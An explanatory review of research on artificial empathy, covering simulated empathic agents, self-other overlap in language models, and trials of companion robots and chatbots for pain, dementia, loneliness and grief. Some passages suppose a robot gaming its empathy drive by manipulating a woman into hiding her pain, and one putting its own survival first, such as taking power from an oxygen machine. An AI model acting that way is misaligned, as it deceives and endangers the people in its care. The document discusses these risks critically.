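The open-field experiment also bears on the argument that mutual dependence leads to care. Each agent might one day need the other to rescue it, yet the uncoupled agents did not learn to keep each other alive. Christov-Moore and colleagues could fairly answer that their argument concerns the long run and the agents were too short-sighted. The training discounted future rewards by 1 per cent per step, and an immobile agent took about 300 steps to die. A reward 300 steps away would count for only about a twentieth of an immediate one. Agents that planned much further ahead might have looked after their rescuers, which would be worth testing.

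Yoshida and Man also tried leaving the decoder untrained, so its guesses about the partner's energy depended on random settings. To their surprise, coupled pairs in the row of squares still survived an average of 1,125 to 1,628 steps, several times longer than pairs without coupling. These averages are uncertain by about 800 steps either way, so some runs may have gone well and others badly. This did not happen in the simpler game. They suspect the difference arose because energy in the row of squares could take any value, while in the simpler game it could only be high or low.

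Perhaps a random decoder sometimes happens to produce bigger numbers for hungrier partners, giving the coupling a signal it can use. If so, an agent with the right motive can do some good even with a very poor estimate of its partner's needs. Training the decoder clearly helped possessors with both kinds of empathy. For those with coupling alone, the ranges with and without training overlap too much to tell whether training helped.

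A companion robot would differ from these agents more fundamentally, because it would not express pain the way a person does. The possessor could learn what its partner's expressions meant by studying its own, because both agents expressed hunger identically. A robot that whirs when its motors overheat can't learn from this why a retired teacher groans. Yoshida and Man acknowledge that their method assumes some physiological similarity. A robot could learn about groans from recordings of people instead, but its own pain would then contribute nothing to its understanding of the teacher's.

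The agents also could not escape a partner's distress, because a coupled possessor could reduce the partner's share of its drive only by passing food. Wyrick (2025) notes in *Mirror-Neuron Patterns in AI Alignment* that people can be so overwhelmed by another person's pain that they relieve their own discomfort instead of helping. A coupled robot with more freedom might do the same. Its drive would depend on its estimate of the teacher's pain, and that estimate might fall if the robot left the room or convinced her that complaining made things worse. If she learned to keep quiet while her hip hurt as much as ever, the robot would receive the same reward as if it had helped.

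### Concern without a body

Another's welfare can also count in a machine's decisions when the machine has no body to protect. Albarracin, Pae and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment*, used active inference, a theory on which agents perceive and act so as to reduce the mismatch between what they expect or prefer and what they encounter. Their agents judged each action by combining two expected costs:

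G_social = (1 − λ) × G_self + λ × G_other

G_self is the cost to the agent, and G_other is the cost to its partner. The designer sets λ from 0 (complete self-interest) to 1 (complete devotion to the partner).

The agents played 100 rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma. In each round, the two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 point if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 points and the other gets none, so a selfish player does better by defecting whatever the other does.

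Enough concern for the partner would change this. If an agent is sure that its partner will cooperate, it loses 2 points by cooperating and the partner gains 3. It should therefore cooperate when 3λ is greater than 2(1 − λ), or when λ is above 0.4. If it is sure that the partner will defect, it loses only 1 point by cooperating and the partner gains 4, so it should cooperate when λ is above 0.2. In the simulations, pairs with equal λ cooperated in about half the rounds at 0.4 and in more than 80 per cent at 0.5.

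At λ = 0, agents that learned to predict their partners cooperated barely more than agents that did not. This agrees with Yoshida and Man's finding that knowing another's state does not create a reason to help. But Albarracin and colleagues' agents had no energy to maintain and nothing to lose except points, and they still cooperated once λ was high enough. Cooperation in these simulations therefore did not require vulnerability, which had not been enough to produce helping in Yoshida and Man's. Albarracin and colleagues claim to model only concern, without shared feeling, and they acknowledge that they set the level of concern from outside instead of letting it arise from the agent's needs.

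The weights in the two studies are easy to compare, since an agent that gives its own need a weight of 1 and its partner's a weight of 0.5 has a λ of one third. That was ample for sharing food, but it would probably be too little for reliable cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where helping requires a larger sacrifice. A designer therefore could not expect one level of concern to produce every kind of help.

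Fixed concern also makes an agent easy to exploit. When an agent with a λ of 0.6 met one with a λ of 0, it kept cooperating while the other defected, and it lost by 5 points a round. Better predictions could not protect it, because its λ never changed. Some unconditional concern would be welcome in a companion robot, since a woman in pain should not have to show the robot sympathy to receive it. But if the robot did whatever relieved apparent distress, a dishonest visitor could fake crying to make it reveal where she kept her bank card.

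Self-other overlap, which Marc Carauleanu and colleagues proposed for language models in 2024, is a less direct way to build in concern. A language model represents the text it processes as long lists of numbers, and the method trains the model to make its representations of itself and of others more alike. This comes close to Damasio's demand that a machine treat harm to others as harm to itself, but it doesn't give the machine anything to lose.

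Kuhn, Pang and Chauhan (2026), in *Artificial Empathy*, grant that such training can produce behaviour that looks right, but object that it relies mainly on intuition and works only if researchers can correctly identify which numbers represent the model itself and which represent others. Their own system uses a trained agent as a template for recognising other agents. In a small simulated grid, it learned to imitate an agent heading for one edge, despite a decoy that moved at random. So far the system only works out how another agent behaves, and they have not yet combined that agent's aims with its own. They also chose a template similar in structure to the observed agent and have not tested a less similar one.

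Wyrick found that overlap between representations of self and others can develop without anyone training for it directly. Small artificial networks developed these shared patterns while learning a cooperative game, provided that the networks were a suitable size and the players' outcomes were linked. The patterns supported cooperation.

More overlap is not always better, however. In Asada's stages, a robot becomes more empathic as it learns to distinguish itself from others. Complete overlap would be closer to contagion, and a robot that could not tell the teacher's pain from its own might call an engineer when she needed a doctor.

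### Would it suffer, and would it defend itself?

Lim and Yalçin raise two objections to giving robots pain of their own. The first is that it might be cruel. If a robot could really feel pain, building it to share the teacher's pain would create two sufferers instead of one. Lim and Yalçin ask whether any benefit could justify this, and whether it is necessary at all.

One reply is that present designs do not involve suffering. Sharkey (2024), in *Could a robot feel pain?*, distinguishes pain from nociception, which is the detection of damage, and argues that experiencing pain implies sentience and the ability to suffer. Affetto's sensors detect blows, and the simulated agents' hunger is a number in a formula, so neither has to involve any experience. But this reply removes part of the appeal of artificial pain, because a robot that does not feel its own pain does not feel the teacher's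 either. Anyone who thinks real empathy requires felt pain has to accept the moral risk of creating it.

*Artificial consciousness* describes two other responses. One is a proposal to suspend research on artificial consciousness until 2050, because a conscious machine might be able to suffer. The other is to look for a form of consciousness without suffering, perhaps similar to the meditative states of Buddhist tradition. A robot in such a state might make a calm companion, but it could hardly learn about pain by feeling it, as Asada intends.

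Some people would be content with a robot that feels no pain. In *Human preferences for cognitive and emotional capabilities in robots*, seven survey responses, about 8 per cent, expressed a preference for robots that understand people's states without having feelings of their own. One person did not expect robots to feel pain but wanted them to understand it, including "how it manifests and what consequences it might have". Seven responses are very few, but Albarracin and colleagues' results also suggest that a machine can take another's welfare into account without feeling pain.

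Lim and Yalçin's second objection is that a robot driven to reduce its own pain would have something like a survival instinct. It might try to eliminate whatever hurt it, including the people who wanted its empathy. If the robot's pain were coupled to theirs, the people in the worst pain would cause it the most distress.

According to Science News, Man and Damasio think self-protecting robots would not be dangerous if they also had empathy, and propose two rules for them, "Feel good" and "Feel empathy". They argue that an obligatory link between a robot's feelings and other people's would make it behave ethically. Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics put the protection of humans first and the robot's protection of itself last, whereas Man and Damasio start with the robot's own condition and rely on the link to protect everyone else.

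How well the link would protect people depends on its strength. When both agents in Yoshida and Man's food-sharing game are hungry and w is 0.5, the possessor's total drive is 1.55 if it eats and 3.02 if it passes the food, so it feeds itself. Suppose a robot with the same weights had to share a backup battery with the teacher's oxygen machine during a power cut. It would take the power for itself if it rated the two needs as equally urgent.

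A weight above 1 would reverse that choice. Designers could also make the robot treat its own shutdown as a minor loss. Both changes would make the robot safer because its own survival would matter less in its decisions, but they would also weaken the drive from which Christov-Moore and colleagues expect care to develop.

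## Do companion robots ease pain and distress in illness?

Robots that cannot be hurt already keep company with people in pain. Hospitals have tried them with children about to have a needle procedure, and researchers have tested PARO, a robotic seal, with healthy adults in pain and with people who have dementia. Most of the hospital robots spend only a few minutes with each child, so they are less of a companion than a robot in someone's home. But some of their trials can show whether a robot's empathy adds to the relief it brings.

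### Why a needle might hurt less beside a robot

Suppose a robot starts talking to a six-year-old girl who is about to have an injection. The injection might hurt less because she watches the robot instead of the needle. Such distraction has "a robust evidence base" for reducing children's pain, according to *The Effect of Robot-Led Distraction during Needle Procedures on Pain-Related Memory Bias*. The robot might also coach her to breathe slowly, or soothe her if it has soft fur to stroke. She might be thrilled to meet a robot, though the thrill would wear off by her tenth visit. Or she might feel that the robot understands how frightened she is.

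A companion robot may ease patients' pain or distress by distracting them, teaching them to breathe slowly, or making them feel understood. Only the last of these gives designers a reason to make the robot empathic, because a cartoon can also distract patients and a recording can also teach slow breathing. A trial that compares a robot with no robot can't separate these causes, so researchers need narrower comparisons.

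| Possible cause of relief | Comparison that would test it |
|---|---|
| Distraction | A robot and an equally absorbing film |
| Coaching | The same robot with and without breathing lessons |
| Touch | Stroking the robot and having it nearby |
| Novelty | The first meeting and the tenth |
| Feeling understood | The same robot, game and lessons, with replies that do or do not fit the child's feelings |

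### Robots and no robots

Beran, Ramirez-Serrano and colleagues (2013) report in *Reducing children's pain and distress towards flu vaccinations* what they believe was the first test of whether a robot could reduce children's pain during a medical procedure. They randomly assigned 57 children, aged nearly seven on average, to have a flu vaccination either in the usual way or with a humanoid robot that used cognitive-behavioural strategies, techniques for coping with pain and fear by changing what one thinks and does.

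Children, parents, nurses and researchers all rated pain and distress lower when the robot was there. The effect sizes ranged from 0.49 to 0.90 in Cohen's d, which is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of scores. Researchers usually call 0.5 moderate and 0.8 large. But the children, parents and nurses could all see whether a robot was in the room, and people who expect a robot to help may report less pain. *Humanoid robotics in health care*, which seems to describe the same 57 children, also reports that they smiled more often with the robot but did not cry less.

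*Bringing a socially assistive robot to the paediatric emergency department* (2025) describes the effects of robot distraction during needle procedures as "generally positive", but the results for pain are more mixed. *Socially Assistive Robots for Pain Management and Emotional Responses* (Hsu, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 13 randomised trials with 619 children and teenagers in hospital. Only one of the six trials that measured pain found a significant difference.

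In one of the six, 86 children in a Canadian emergency department were given an intravenous line, a thin tube into a vein. Half of them had a robot that talked them through breathing exercises and danced. The children with the robot rated their pain at 2.7 out of 10 on average, compared with 3.7 for the others, but a difference of that size could easily be due to chance. Observers saw less distress in the children with the robot, by a little over a third of a standard deviation. The robot had technical problems, including freezing and falling over, with 26 of its 43 children.

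Another Canadian trial found no benefit. Kauppinen, Forsman and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Social Robots in Relieving Children's and Adolescents' Anxiety*, describe how 45 children spent about ten minutes before surgery with a robot that greeted them by name and taught them to breathe deeply. They later rated the pain of an intravenous line at 2.74 on average, compared with 2.76 for the 58 children who had not met the robot. Anaesthetists and research assistants, who did not know which children had met the robot, saw no difference in pain either.

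Timing may explain the result. The robot in this surgical trial gave its lesson before the needle, while Beran's robot interacted with the children during the injection. If distraction produces most of the relief, a robot has to distract the patient while the needle is going in. Everyone in the surgical trial also had a numbing cream, which left less pain for the robot to reduce.

The evidence on anxiety is better but still limited. Kauppinen and colleagues pooled two trials with 302 children at a dental school in Istanbul, where a robot distracted them with speech, movement or facial expressions. After treatment, the children's anxiety was about half a point lower on a five-face scale. Hsu and colleagues combined three other trials, in which children rated their own anxiety, and could not rule out that the robots had no effect.

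One of those three used the Macrobot, a toy that sells for $27 to $78 and can follow a child, respond to clapping and repeat sounds it has recorded. In Turkey, 42 children had the toy, a parent and a nurse beside them when they first got up and walked after day surgery. They were less anxious than 42 children who had only the parent and the nurse, with an effect size of about 0.6. The researchers assigned the children by tossing a coin each week, so nobody was blind to the treatment. If the toy did calm the children, it did so without being able to detect their anxiety.

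### An empathic and a distracting version of one robot

Trost, Chrysilla and colleagues (2020), in *Socially-Assistive Robots Using Empathy to Reduce Pain and Distress*, studied 31 children, about ten years old on average, who needed an intravenous line before a scan at a hospital in Los Angeles. All the children had help from a child life specialist, whose job is to prepare children for procedures and help them cope. Ten had no robot, ten had a small robot that played a dress-up game with them on a tablet, and eleven had an empathic version of the same robot.

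The empathic robot told the child that its role was to care about her and support her. Its scripted words and facial expression changed with how much fear or pain she reported. It also helped the specialist prepare her and practised deep breathing with her. A member of the research team operated the robot.

On a scale from 1 to 8, the children gave the empathic robot an average of 7.3 for having feelings and the distracting one 4.3. They also agreed more strongly that the empathic robot had made the needle hurt less (7.5 against 4.9). But the three groups did not differ significantly in the children's own ratings of pain and fear, or in the pain that two observers scored from videos.

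Trost and colleagues instead emphasise the average scores, which, after the line was in, were lowest in the empathic group and highest in the group with the dress-up game. They take this to suggest that empathy makes robots more useful in painful procedures. But the observers had already given the empathic group the lowest pain scores at the beginning of the session, when the robot had had little chance to help. Also, no child in the empathic group had previously had more than 15 intravenous lines, whereas four in the distraction group and six in the group without a robot had. Repeated painful procedures can make children more sensitive to pain, so the children in the empathic group may have been less sensitive to begin with.

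The dress-up game may also have been a poor distraction, especially for the older children, since those who played it reported more pain and fear at the end than those who had no robot. An empathic robot could therefore do better than the game without helping much.

Even if the advantage was real, empathy may not have caused it, because only the empathic version taught deep breathing. A robot that taught the same exercise without showing empathy might have helped children just as much.

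With about ten children in each group, the trial could reliably detect only a very large effect, about 1.3 standard deviations. Reliably detecting an effect of 0.5 would have taken about 64 children per group, so the trial leaves open whether empathy eases pain. It does show how easily a robot can seem empathic. With a script and a human operator, the robot scored near the top of the scale for having feelings, and children credited it with relief that their pain ratings did not clearly confirm.

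*Using a humanoid robot to reduce procedural pain in children with cancer* (Ouellette, Stinson and colleagues, 2017) describes another trial, in which a robot coached children while staff put a needle into a port, a device under the skin through which patients receive drugs. In the results that Hsu and colleagues list, 19 children had this coaching and 21 had the same robot as a distraction. The coached children rated their pain at 1.0 on average and the distracted children at 1.4, with no significant difference in pain or distress. The trial was small, and the robot lost its connection or repeated itself in 14 of the 40 sessions, but the results give no sign that coaching by a robot works much better than distraction.

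### Why the pooled result for pain is unreliable

Hsu and colleagues reach a more hopeful conclusion about pain. They combined five trials in a meta-analysis, an average that gives more weight to precise results, and found that robots reduced pain by 0.89 points. The uncertainty range was 0.47 to 1.32 points, so the result looks secure.

However, Trost's trial supplied 85 per cent of the weight in the meta-analysis, although it was one of the smallest and found no significant difference. It received so much weight because the meta-analysis lists the spread of its pain scores as only 0.3 to 0.4 points, compared with about 2 to 3 points in the other four trials. If the children's scores had varied so little, the gap of 0.92 points between the groups would have been about six times its margin of error, and Trost and colleagues would almost certainly have found it significant. The listed figures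 may be standard errors, which measure the uncertainty of an average and are always smaller than the spread of the scores.

Without Trost's trial, the listed figures for the other four trials give an average pain reduction of about three-quarters of a point. The uncertainty ranges from about two points less pain to more than half a point more, so the robots might have made no difference. Hsu and colleagues warn that one trial may have had too much influence.

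In two of the five trials, every child had a robot. One compared coaching with distraction. The other tested the effect of having the mother present. Nine girls in an American hospital spent half an hour with PARO alone, and nine spent it with PARO and their mothers. The girls whose mothers joined in reported much less pain, 2.8 against 5.1. This was the only one of the six trials to find a significant difference in pain.

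### Stroking PARO

Geva, Uzefovsky and Levy-Tzedek (2020), in *Touching the social robot PARO reduces pain perception and salivary oxytocin levels*, strapped a hot probe to the forearms of 83 healthy young adults in a laboratory. They used temperatures that each person had earlier found mildly or strongly painful. The robot seal PARO was absent throughout for 20 participants, and the other 63 felt the heat once without it, once with it moving nearby, and once while stroking it with their other hand.

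Ratings of strong pain fell from 5.1 out of 10 to 4.1 with PARO nearby and to 3.1 when people stroked it. But ratings also fell among people who had no contact with PARO, from 5.7 to 4.3 and then 4.8, after they read an article about an astronomer. PARO's presence alone may therefore have done nothing for strong pain, and about half of the drop during stroking might have happened anyway. Ratings of mild pain did not change significantly without PARO, but fell from 1.4 to 0.8 when people stroked it.

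Geva and colleagues consider relaxation and distraction more plausible explanations for the result than the blocking of pain signals that can come from rubbing a sore place. Rubbing probably does not explain it, because people stroked PARO with the arm that was not being heated. Geva and colleagues also suggest that people formed a social connection with the seal. This is supported by the larger drop in strong pain among people who felt more able to communicate with PARO (2.5 points against 1.3). However, people answered the question about communication at the end, when those whose pain had eased may have felt warmer towards the seal.

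*Interaction Matters* (Geva, Hermoni and Levy-Tzedek, 2022) tested whether PARO's responses help relieve pain or only its fur does. Thirty healthy adults stroked a working PARO during heat-induced pain, and thirty others stroked one that was switched off, without knowing it was a robot. Mild pain fell by 1.3 points with the working seal and by only 0.2 with the inactive one, although both groups found it about equally pleasant to touch. A soft object alone therefore did little for mild pain. But a seal that moves and cries is also more interesting than one that lies still, so distraction could explain the result as much as a sense of company.

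Strong pain fell by a similar amount whether PARO was on or off. Its soft fur may be enough when pain is strong, but there was no group without PARO, and in the earlier experiment strong pain fell even among people who never saw the robot.

Hsu and colleagues report a similar result from a trial in an American hospital. Children who met Huggable, a robotic bear that a person controlled remotely, showed more positive emotion than children with an ordinary teddy bear, but these two groups did not differ in pain. The trial included only 29 children.

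PARO's effect on pain therefore seems real but modest, and the best evidence for it comes from healthy people in their twenties. They felt bursts of heat that each lasted less than a minute and that they knew were harmless. Someone kept awake by arthritis can't assume that her pain will be brief or harmless.

### PARO in dementia care

Most studies of PARO concern mood and behaviour in older people. *Increasing efficiency and well-being* (2023), a review of assistive devices, counted seven studies in which PARO significantly improved some aspect of well-being. This count does not show how much of the benefit an ordinary soft toy would have provided.

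In *Use of a Robotic Seal as a Therapeutic Tool*, Moyle, Jones and colleagues (2017) tested PARO, a robotic seal, with 415 people with dementia in 28 Australian care homes. Some homes gave residents a working PARO for 15 minutes, three times a week, for ten weeks. Others followed the same schedule using a PARO with its robotic features disabled, and a third group continued their usual care. Staff left each resident alone with the seal so that any benefit would come from the seal and not from a helper.

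Residents looked at the working seal more than at the disabled one (effect size 0.61) and talked to it slightly more (0.29). But in the main analysis, the two seals did not differ significantly in their effects on pleasure, sadness, anxiety or agitation. In the videos, the working seal reduced agitation more than usual care did, but by a tiny amount (0.12). Staff questionnaires, many of them incomplete, showed no difference between the groups.

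The results for pleasure suggest that novelty mattered. The table gives the effect sizes where the working PARO did significantly better.

| Time | Compared with usual care | Compared with the disabled seal |
|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | 0.78 | 0.59 |
| Week 5 | 0.60 | No significant difference |
| Week 10 | 0.35 | No significant difference |
| Week 15, five weeks after the sessions ended | No significant difference | No significant difference |

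A few residents became angry, for instance when the seal interrupted what they were doing or when someone took it away. Moyle and colleagues conclude that a soft toy may be enough where money is short. Hsu and colleagues say a PARO costs about $6,000.

The trial cannot settle whether PARO helps people with dementia who are in pain, because it excluded anyone with unremitting pain.

### Relief without understanding

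PARO responds to stroking whether or not the person is in pain. If PARO eases pain even slightly, then a machine can relieve pain without understanding it. Advocates of empathic robots therefore cannot cite PARO's successes, or those of a dancing robot in an emergency department, as evidence that empathy works.

The conclusion is narrow, however. Paracetamol also relieves pain without understanding it, but doctors still have good reason to listen to their patients. A robot that understood pain might still do better than PARO, or do things that PARO cannot.

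Companion robots could help by noticing pain. A man with advanced dementia may be unable to say that his hip hurts, and staff may mistake his shouting for agitation. PARO might calm him for fifteen minutes, but his hip would remain untreated. A robot with enough cognitive empathy to connect his shouting with standing up could tell a nurse.

Understanding could also help a robot choose between kinds of support. One child wants a song while the needle goes in, and another wants to watch it and know exactly what is happening. Distracting the second child could make her feel that the adults are hiding something.

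Pain can also frighten people because of what they think it means. A woman who has had breast cancer may lie awake over a backache that would not have worried her before the cancer. Stroking a robot seal might relax her, but it would not help her say what she is afraid of or decide whether to ring the clinic. The trials in hospitals and laboratories measured how much something hurt over a few minutes, so they could not have detected this kind of help.

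The trials also don't show what happens over a long illness. Eleven of the 13 that Hsu and colleagues reviewed used a single session. Feeling understood might matter more as novelty fades. The result for the girls who had both PARO and their mothers with them faintly suggests that it does matter, since their mothers presumably understood them better than the seal did. But a mother is also familiar, protective and good at distracting her daughter, and no group had a mother without PARO.

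A better test would give every child the same robot, game and breathing lessons. For half the children, the robot would respond to what they said and how they seemed. The others would hear replies it had given to someone else, which would be equally kind but would fit only by chance. If the first group had less pain, the likely reason would be that the replies fit the child, whether or not the robot felt anything. About 130 children would be enough to detect a moderate effect. They would need to come back several times, until the robot was no longer a novelty.

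## Do empathic machines help people through grief and loneliness?

Dorothy Elicati, a New York widow, says her robot ElliQ makes her feel cared for. She told Fortune that she seriously wondered whether she "could have made it" through the months after her husband's death without it. She became very depressed, but she could talk to ElliQ. Grief often eases with time, and nobody can know how she would have fared without the robot. To learn whether robots help people like her, researchers have to compare people who have one with similar people who do not, and few have done so.

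### What ElliQ's users report

*ElliQ, an AI-Driven Social Robot to Alleviate Loneliness* (Broadbent, Loveys and colleagues, 2024) is the main published evaluation of the robot. The chief executive of ElliQ's maker, Intuition Robotics, co-wrote it. Elizabeth Broadbent, a health psychologist at the University of Auckland, says in Demaitre's *CoBot-I-7 scale study finds that Intuition Robotics’ ElliQ provides companionship* (2024) that the company mainly ran the study.

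The researchers approached 278 people who had ElliQ at home, and 173 completed a short survey. Of those 173, 80 per cent agreed that they felt less lonely when the robot was with them, 74 per cent said their quality of life was better or very much better, and 56 per cent said it helped them connect with other people. ElliQ asked the questions itself, and owners who had grown fond of it may have been reluctant to rate it badly. Respondents had also used it on more days than non-respondents. If none of the 105 non-respondents felt less lonely, the share of all 278 who did would be 50 per cent.

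The survey had no comparison group. Demaitre's article mentions "randomized controls", but the paper describes none, and Broadbent says in the same article that a randomised trial should come next.

Other reports of ElliQ's success give higher figures.

| Who reported it | People | Claim about loneliness |
|---|---|---|
| Broadbent and colleagues | 173 | 80% felt less lonely when the robot was with them |
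| ElliQ's blog | The same 173 | ElliQ reduced loneliness for 95.9% |
| New York State | 107, some of them also among the 173 | A 95% reduction in loneliness |
| Press release on the Washington State pilot | Not stated | 95% reported reduced loneliness |

The ElliQ blog may have counted weaker answers as well. When Broadbent and colleagues included people who called their lives only "somewhat better", the share reporting a better quality of life rose from 74 to 90 per cent. New York's figure probably means that 95 per cent of people reported some improvement, though read literally it would mean that loneliness had almost vanished. The Washington press release, carried by PR Newswire, also says that 43 per cent of participants felt safer, less lonely and less anxious because of ElliQ, which is hard to reconcile with 95 per cent. The pilot was small, with 20 people according to OPB's *Would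 you leave grandma with a companion robot?* (2023).

Intuition Robotics' *ElliQ Study Protocol* (2019) names the company as sponsor of a randomised trial of ElliQ. According to the registry entry, Baycrest's *Effects of a Proactive Social Robot for Older Adults*, the trial assigned people over 70 who lived alone either to have ElliQ for eight weeks or to wait eight weeks for it. The organisers hoped for 100 participants and enrolled 54. The registry lists the trial as completed, but its results do not seem to have been published. Small trials often go unpublished for mundane reasons, so the missing results prove nothing about the robot, but they would be more useful to a state agency than all four of the percentages above.

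### A Tokyo trial with people behind the robot

*Evaluating the Effectiveness of Digital Social Robots in Reducing Loneliness* (Murayama and Takase, 2025) reports the best recent trial of a talking robot with lonely people. The researchers recruited people in and around Tokyo who were at least 65, lived alone and felt lonely. Their average age was 82, and nearly all were women. The researchers randomly chose 36 of them to receive a small robot called BOCCO emo for four weeks, while 37 others received nothing until later. Five people dropped out.

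The robot greeted its owner, set quizzes and reminded her to take her medicine. But when she told it about her day, a trained human operator read the message and wrote an empathetic reply for the robot to speak. Operators worked in shifts around the clock, and people exchanged about five or six messages a day with them.

On a loneliness scale from 20 to 80, scores fell by 3.7 points with the robot and by 0.6 without it. The difference of 3.1 points (uncertainty range 0.4 to 5.9) is a little under a third of the usual spread of scores. Murayama and Takase had designed the trial around a difference of 7 points, based on an earlier trial of the seal robot PARO. General well-being improved, but depression did not change significantly. Everyone knew whether they had a robot, so expectation may account for some of the benefit.

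One participant, aged 77, said that the daily conversations had encouraged her after the recent loss of her husband. Human operators wrote the robot's replies, so her remark does not show that a robot can console the bereaved on its own. Murayama and Takase think their findings probably apply to automated robots too, because users of such robots describe similar experiences. That seems optimistic, since their participants said they found the robot's speech authentic because it came from human operators and not from AI. The trial shows that a stranger's attention can encourage a lonely woman through a robot, but it does not test a machine's empathy.

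The group that waited received the robot afterwards, and *Participant Characteristics Associated With Loneliness Reduction During a Digital Social Robot Intervention* (Murayama and Takase, 2026) pools both groups. Loneliness fell by 2.6 points on average while people had the robot. Since the first group's scores had fallen by 3.7, the second group's must have fallen by only about 1.5. Yet the paper's statistical model, after adjusting for differences between participants, estimates that the second group improved more, which the researchers find hard to explain. They also found larger falls among people who had little contact with others beforehand. That makes sense, since people who rarely speak to anyone have the most to gain from a robot's company, but the researchers present it only as an idea for a future trial to test.

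### Robots that reply for themselves

Trials of automated machines are less encouraging. *Effectiveness of AI-based conversational and socially assistive agents in older adults* (Gou, Lefebvre and colleagues, 2026) combined eight randomised trials with 611 people, lasting between two and twelve weeks. Most tested robots, but the trials also covered a voice assistant and a computer program for cognitive training. Depression fell slightly, by a quarter of a standard deviation. Only three trials measured loneliness, and their results varied so much that the pooled estimate is compatible with a huge benefit or considerable harm. Programmes built around mental exercises had more consistent effects than those built around companionship, which weakens the case that robots help mainly by caring.

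*A scoping review of generative AI and digital twins in tackling loneliness* (Zhang and Qin, 2026) describes a more favourable study of sixty older people living alone, some of whom had an AI care robot for two months. Those with the robot became less lonely, less socially isolated and less depressed. In interviews they described companionship, a restored daily routine and more confidence in managing by themselves. A robot could provide the routine without any empathy. Some groups of people who used Hyodol, a talking doll used in South Korea, became slightly less lonely, but the change could have been due to chance.

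The two studies of robots running on language models in Zhang and Qin's review mainly collected people's opinions of the robots. In one, older people in London and Osaka liked the idea of company but complained of slow replies and shallow conversation, and worried that the robot would replace people. The researchers then built a version on GPT-4o that answered faster and sounded more natural. People found it easier to use, but their ratings of it as a companion hardly changed.

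Some researchers have measured loneliness only before and after people used a machine. *What People Share With a Robot When Feeling Lonely and Stressed* (2025) reports that loneliness started at about 5.2 points and fell by 0.15 with each of five sessions with a robot called QT. UNSW's *Why AI companionship may be part of the future of aged care* (2026) reports a 16 per cent fall over five weeks in a small Australian pilot, where several residents said they would still rather talk to people. These results justify a proper trial, but lonely people often volunteer for studies at a bad moment and feel somewhat better later, whatever they are given.

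None of these studies set out to treat grief. A planned trial of a talking humanoid called Grace with 74 lonely care home residents might have included many widows and widowers, but the investigators withdrew it, according to the registry entry, Lady Davis Institute's *Humanoid Robot vs Treatment as Usual for Loneliness*. Griefbots, programs that imitate a particular dead person, have attracted more attention. People interviewed for *Exploring public perceptions of artificial intelligence in bereavement support* expected a griefbot to comfort mourners, especially after a sudden death, by letting the relationship seem to continue. But these are opinions about what such a program might do, and a mourner might also find that talking every night to an imitation of her husband made it harder to accept his death.

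### Trials of chatbots

The larger trials of conversation with language models have used chatbots on a screen rather than robots. The best known tested Therabot, a chatbot that Dartmouth College researchers trained on therapeutic conversations written with clinicians' help. Michael Heinz and colleagues reported the trial in 2025 in *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*. They recruited 210 adults with symptoms of depression or anxiety, or at high risk of an eating disorder. About half used Therabot for four weeks, and the rest were on a waiting list.

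Among participants with depression, depression scores on a 27-point scale fell by 6.1 points with Therabot and 2.6 without it. By the eighth week, they had fallen by 7.9 and 4.2 points. That is a large benefit for a program people used for just over six hours on average. Participants also rated their working relationship with Therabot about as highly as patients usually rate theirs with a human therapist.

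The waiting group improved by more than half as much as the Therabot group, so a study without a waiting group would have roughly doubled the apparent effect. The trial also doesn't show what caused the benefit. Therabot used established therapy techniques, such as getting people to question a hopeless thought, and these can work even in a workbook, which has no empathy. Staff also monitored the conversations and stepped in when someone seemed to be at risk. A widow with a companion robot at home could not count on that.

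Julian De Freitas and colleagues studied companionship more directly in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2025). In one experiment, a short conversation with an AI companion reduced loneliness about as much as a conversation with another person, and more than watching online videos. In another, people felt less lonely after talking to a companion each day for a week. The benefit depended largely on feeling heard, which means feeling that the other party listened with attention and respect. This is the best evidence that perceived empathy accounts for some of the benefit.

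An advantage that appears within minutes may not grow over time, however. Ruo-Ning Li and colleagues had people interact daily with either a highly supportive chatbot or a randomly chosen human peer. beSpacific summarized the result in a title, *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. The strangers had no training and were presumably sometimes duller and clumsier than the chatbot. But a stranger can become a friend and can need something in return, which gives a lonely person the chance to matter to someone.

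Results with older people are mixed too. Zhang and Qin describe a three-month study in which 120 people living alone became less lonely and less anxious while using a voice chatbot. They also describe an eight-week experiment with 110 people in which a chatbot's apparent social presence had no significant effect on isolation.

### The same words from a machine

People value a consoling reply less if they think a machine wrote it. In *AI can help people feel heard, but an AI label diminishes this impact* (2024), Yidan Yin, Nan Jia and Cheryl Wakslak asked participants to describe a difficult situation and gave them a reply written by either a person or an AI. The researchers told participants that the reply came from a person or from an AI, regardless of who had written it. The AI's replies made people feel more heard than the human ones did, partly because the AI was better at identifying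 their emotions. But people felt less heard when they believed that a reply came from an AI.

In nine studies of this effect, Anat Perry's team found that the penalty fell mostly on replies that expressed shared feeling and care, and was smaller for replies that mainly showed understanding. People also marked down supposedly human replies if they suspected that the writer had used AI.

People may respond better to a language model's reply because it is well worded, and worse when they learn that an AI wrote it. The first effect can outweigh the second. In experiments by Wenger and colleagues, people rated truthfully labelled AI replies above human ones. De Freitas's participants also felt less lonely after talking to something they knew was an AI.

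Users can hardly avoid knowing that a companion robot is a machine. ElliQ looks like a lamp, and its maker's code of ethics, which Berlinger and colleagues analyse, forbids it to pass for human. It even reminds its owner that it is not a person. Any relief measured in a trial of such a robot therefore already includes the penalty for being known to be a machine. The Tokyo robot had an advantage because its users knew that people were writing to them. If a company replaced those operators with a language model that produced the same sentences, and told the users so, the 3.1-point benefit would probably shrink.

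The detail about shared feeling suggests how an honest robot should talk. The woman in the example had promised to visit her sister, who died before she could go. If the robot said "My heart is breaking for you," it might remind her that it has no heart. "You were going to see her, and now you can't" would show that the robot had followed what she said, without claiming anything about the robot itself. It would therefore be better for the robot to express cognitive empathy. If it claimed to share her grief, it would need to persuade her that the claim was true, and nobody has shown how it could do that.

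These experiments mostly used single written replies from a source the participants had never met. Nobody seems to have measured whether someone who has lived with a robot for a year stops thinking about the label or thinks about it most on the worst nights.

### Feeling better tonight and faring better next year

A conversation can relieve loneliness for an evening without changing the reasons for it. A widow might feel better after every talk with her robot but, over a year, see fewer friends than she would have without it. Most experiments with chatbots measure short-term relief, while the case for giving robots to the bereaved depends at least partly on lasting benefits.

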